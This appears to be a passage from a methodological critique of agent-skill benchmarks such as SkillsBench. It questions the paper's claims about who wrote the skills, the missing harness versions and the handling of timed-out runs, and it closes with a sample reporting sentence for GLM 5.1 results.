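The authorship of the skills is the weakest point. The paper states that contributors wrote them independently of the benchmark, from public repositories or earlier experience, but the outside review traced the skill files it examined to the people who wrote the matching tasks. Readers need to know who wrote each skill.

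The missing harness versions are a smaller fault, but they would make the results harder to reproduce, because an update to a harness can change how it presents skills and therefore change the gain. The paper refers readers to a table for the versions, but the table lists only names. *Embodied Skill Bench* gives specific versions, such as Codex CLI 0.148.0 and Claude Code 2.1.186.

*SkillsBench* counts a timed-out run as a failure only if no properly scored run is available to replace it. This rule could raise the score of a model that often runs out of time. It could also distort the gain from skills if they make runs faster or slower, so a report should state how many runs the evaluator replaced in each condition.

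A single result can include most of the checklist in a few sentences. For GLM 5.1, it might read:

In OpenHands, GLM 5.1 solved 32.7% of 87 tasks without skills and 58.4% with them, averaged over three runs per task. The gain was 25.7 points (95% interval about 17 to 34, treating all runs as independent). People who knew the tasks may have written the skills. The harness made the skills available without naming them in the task, and the agent opened at least one of them in 76% of runs.
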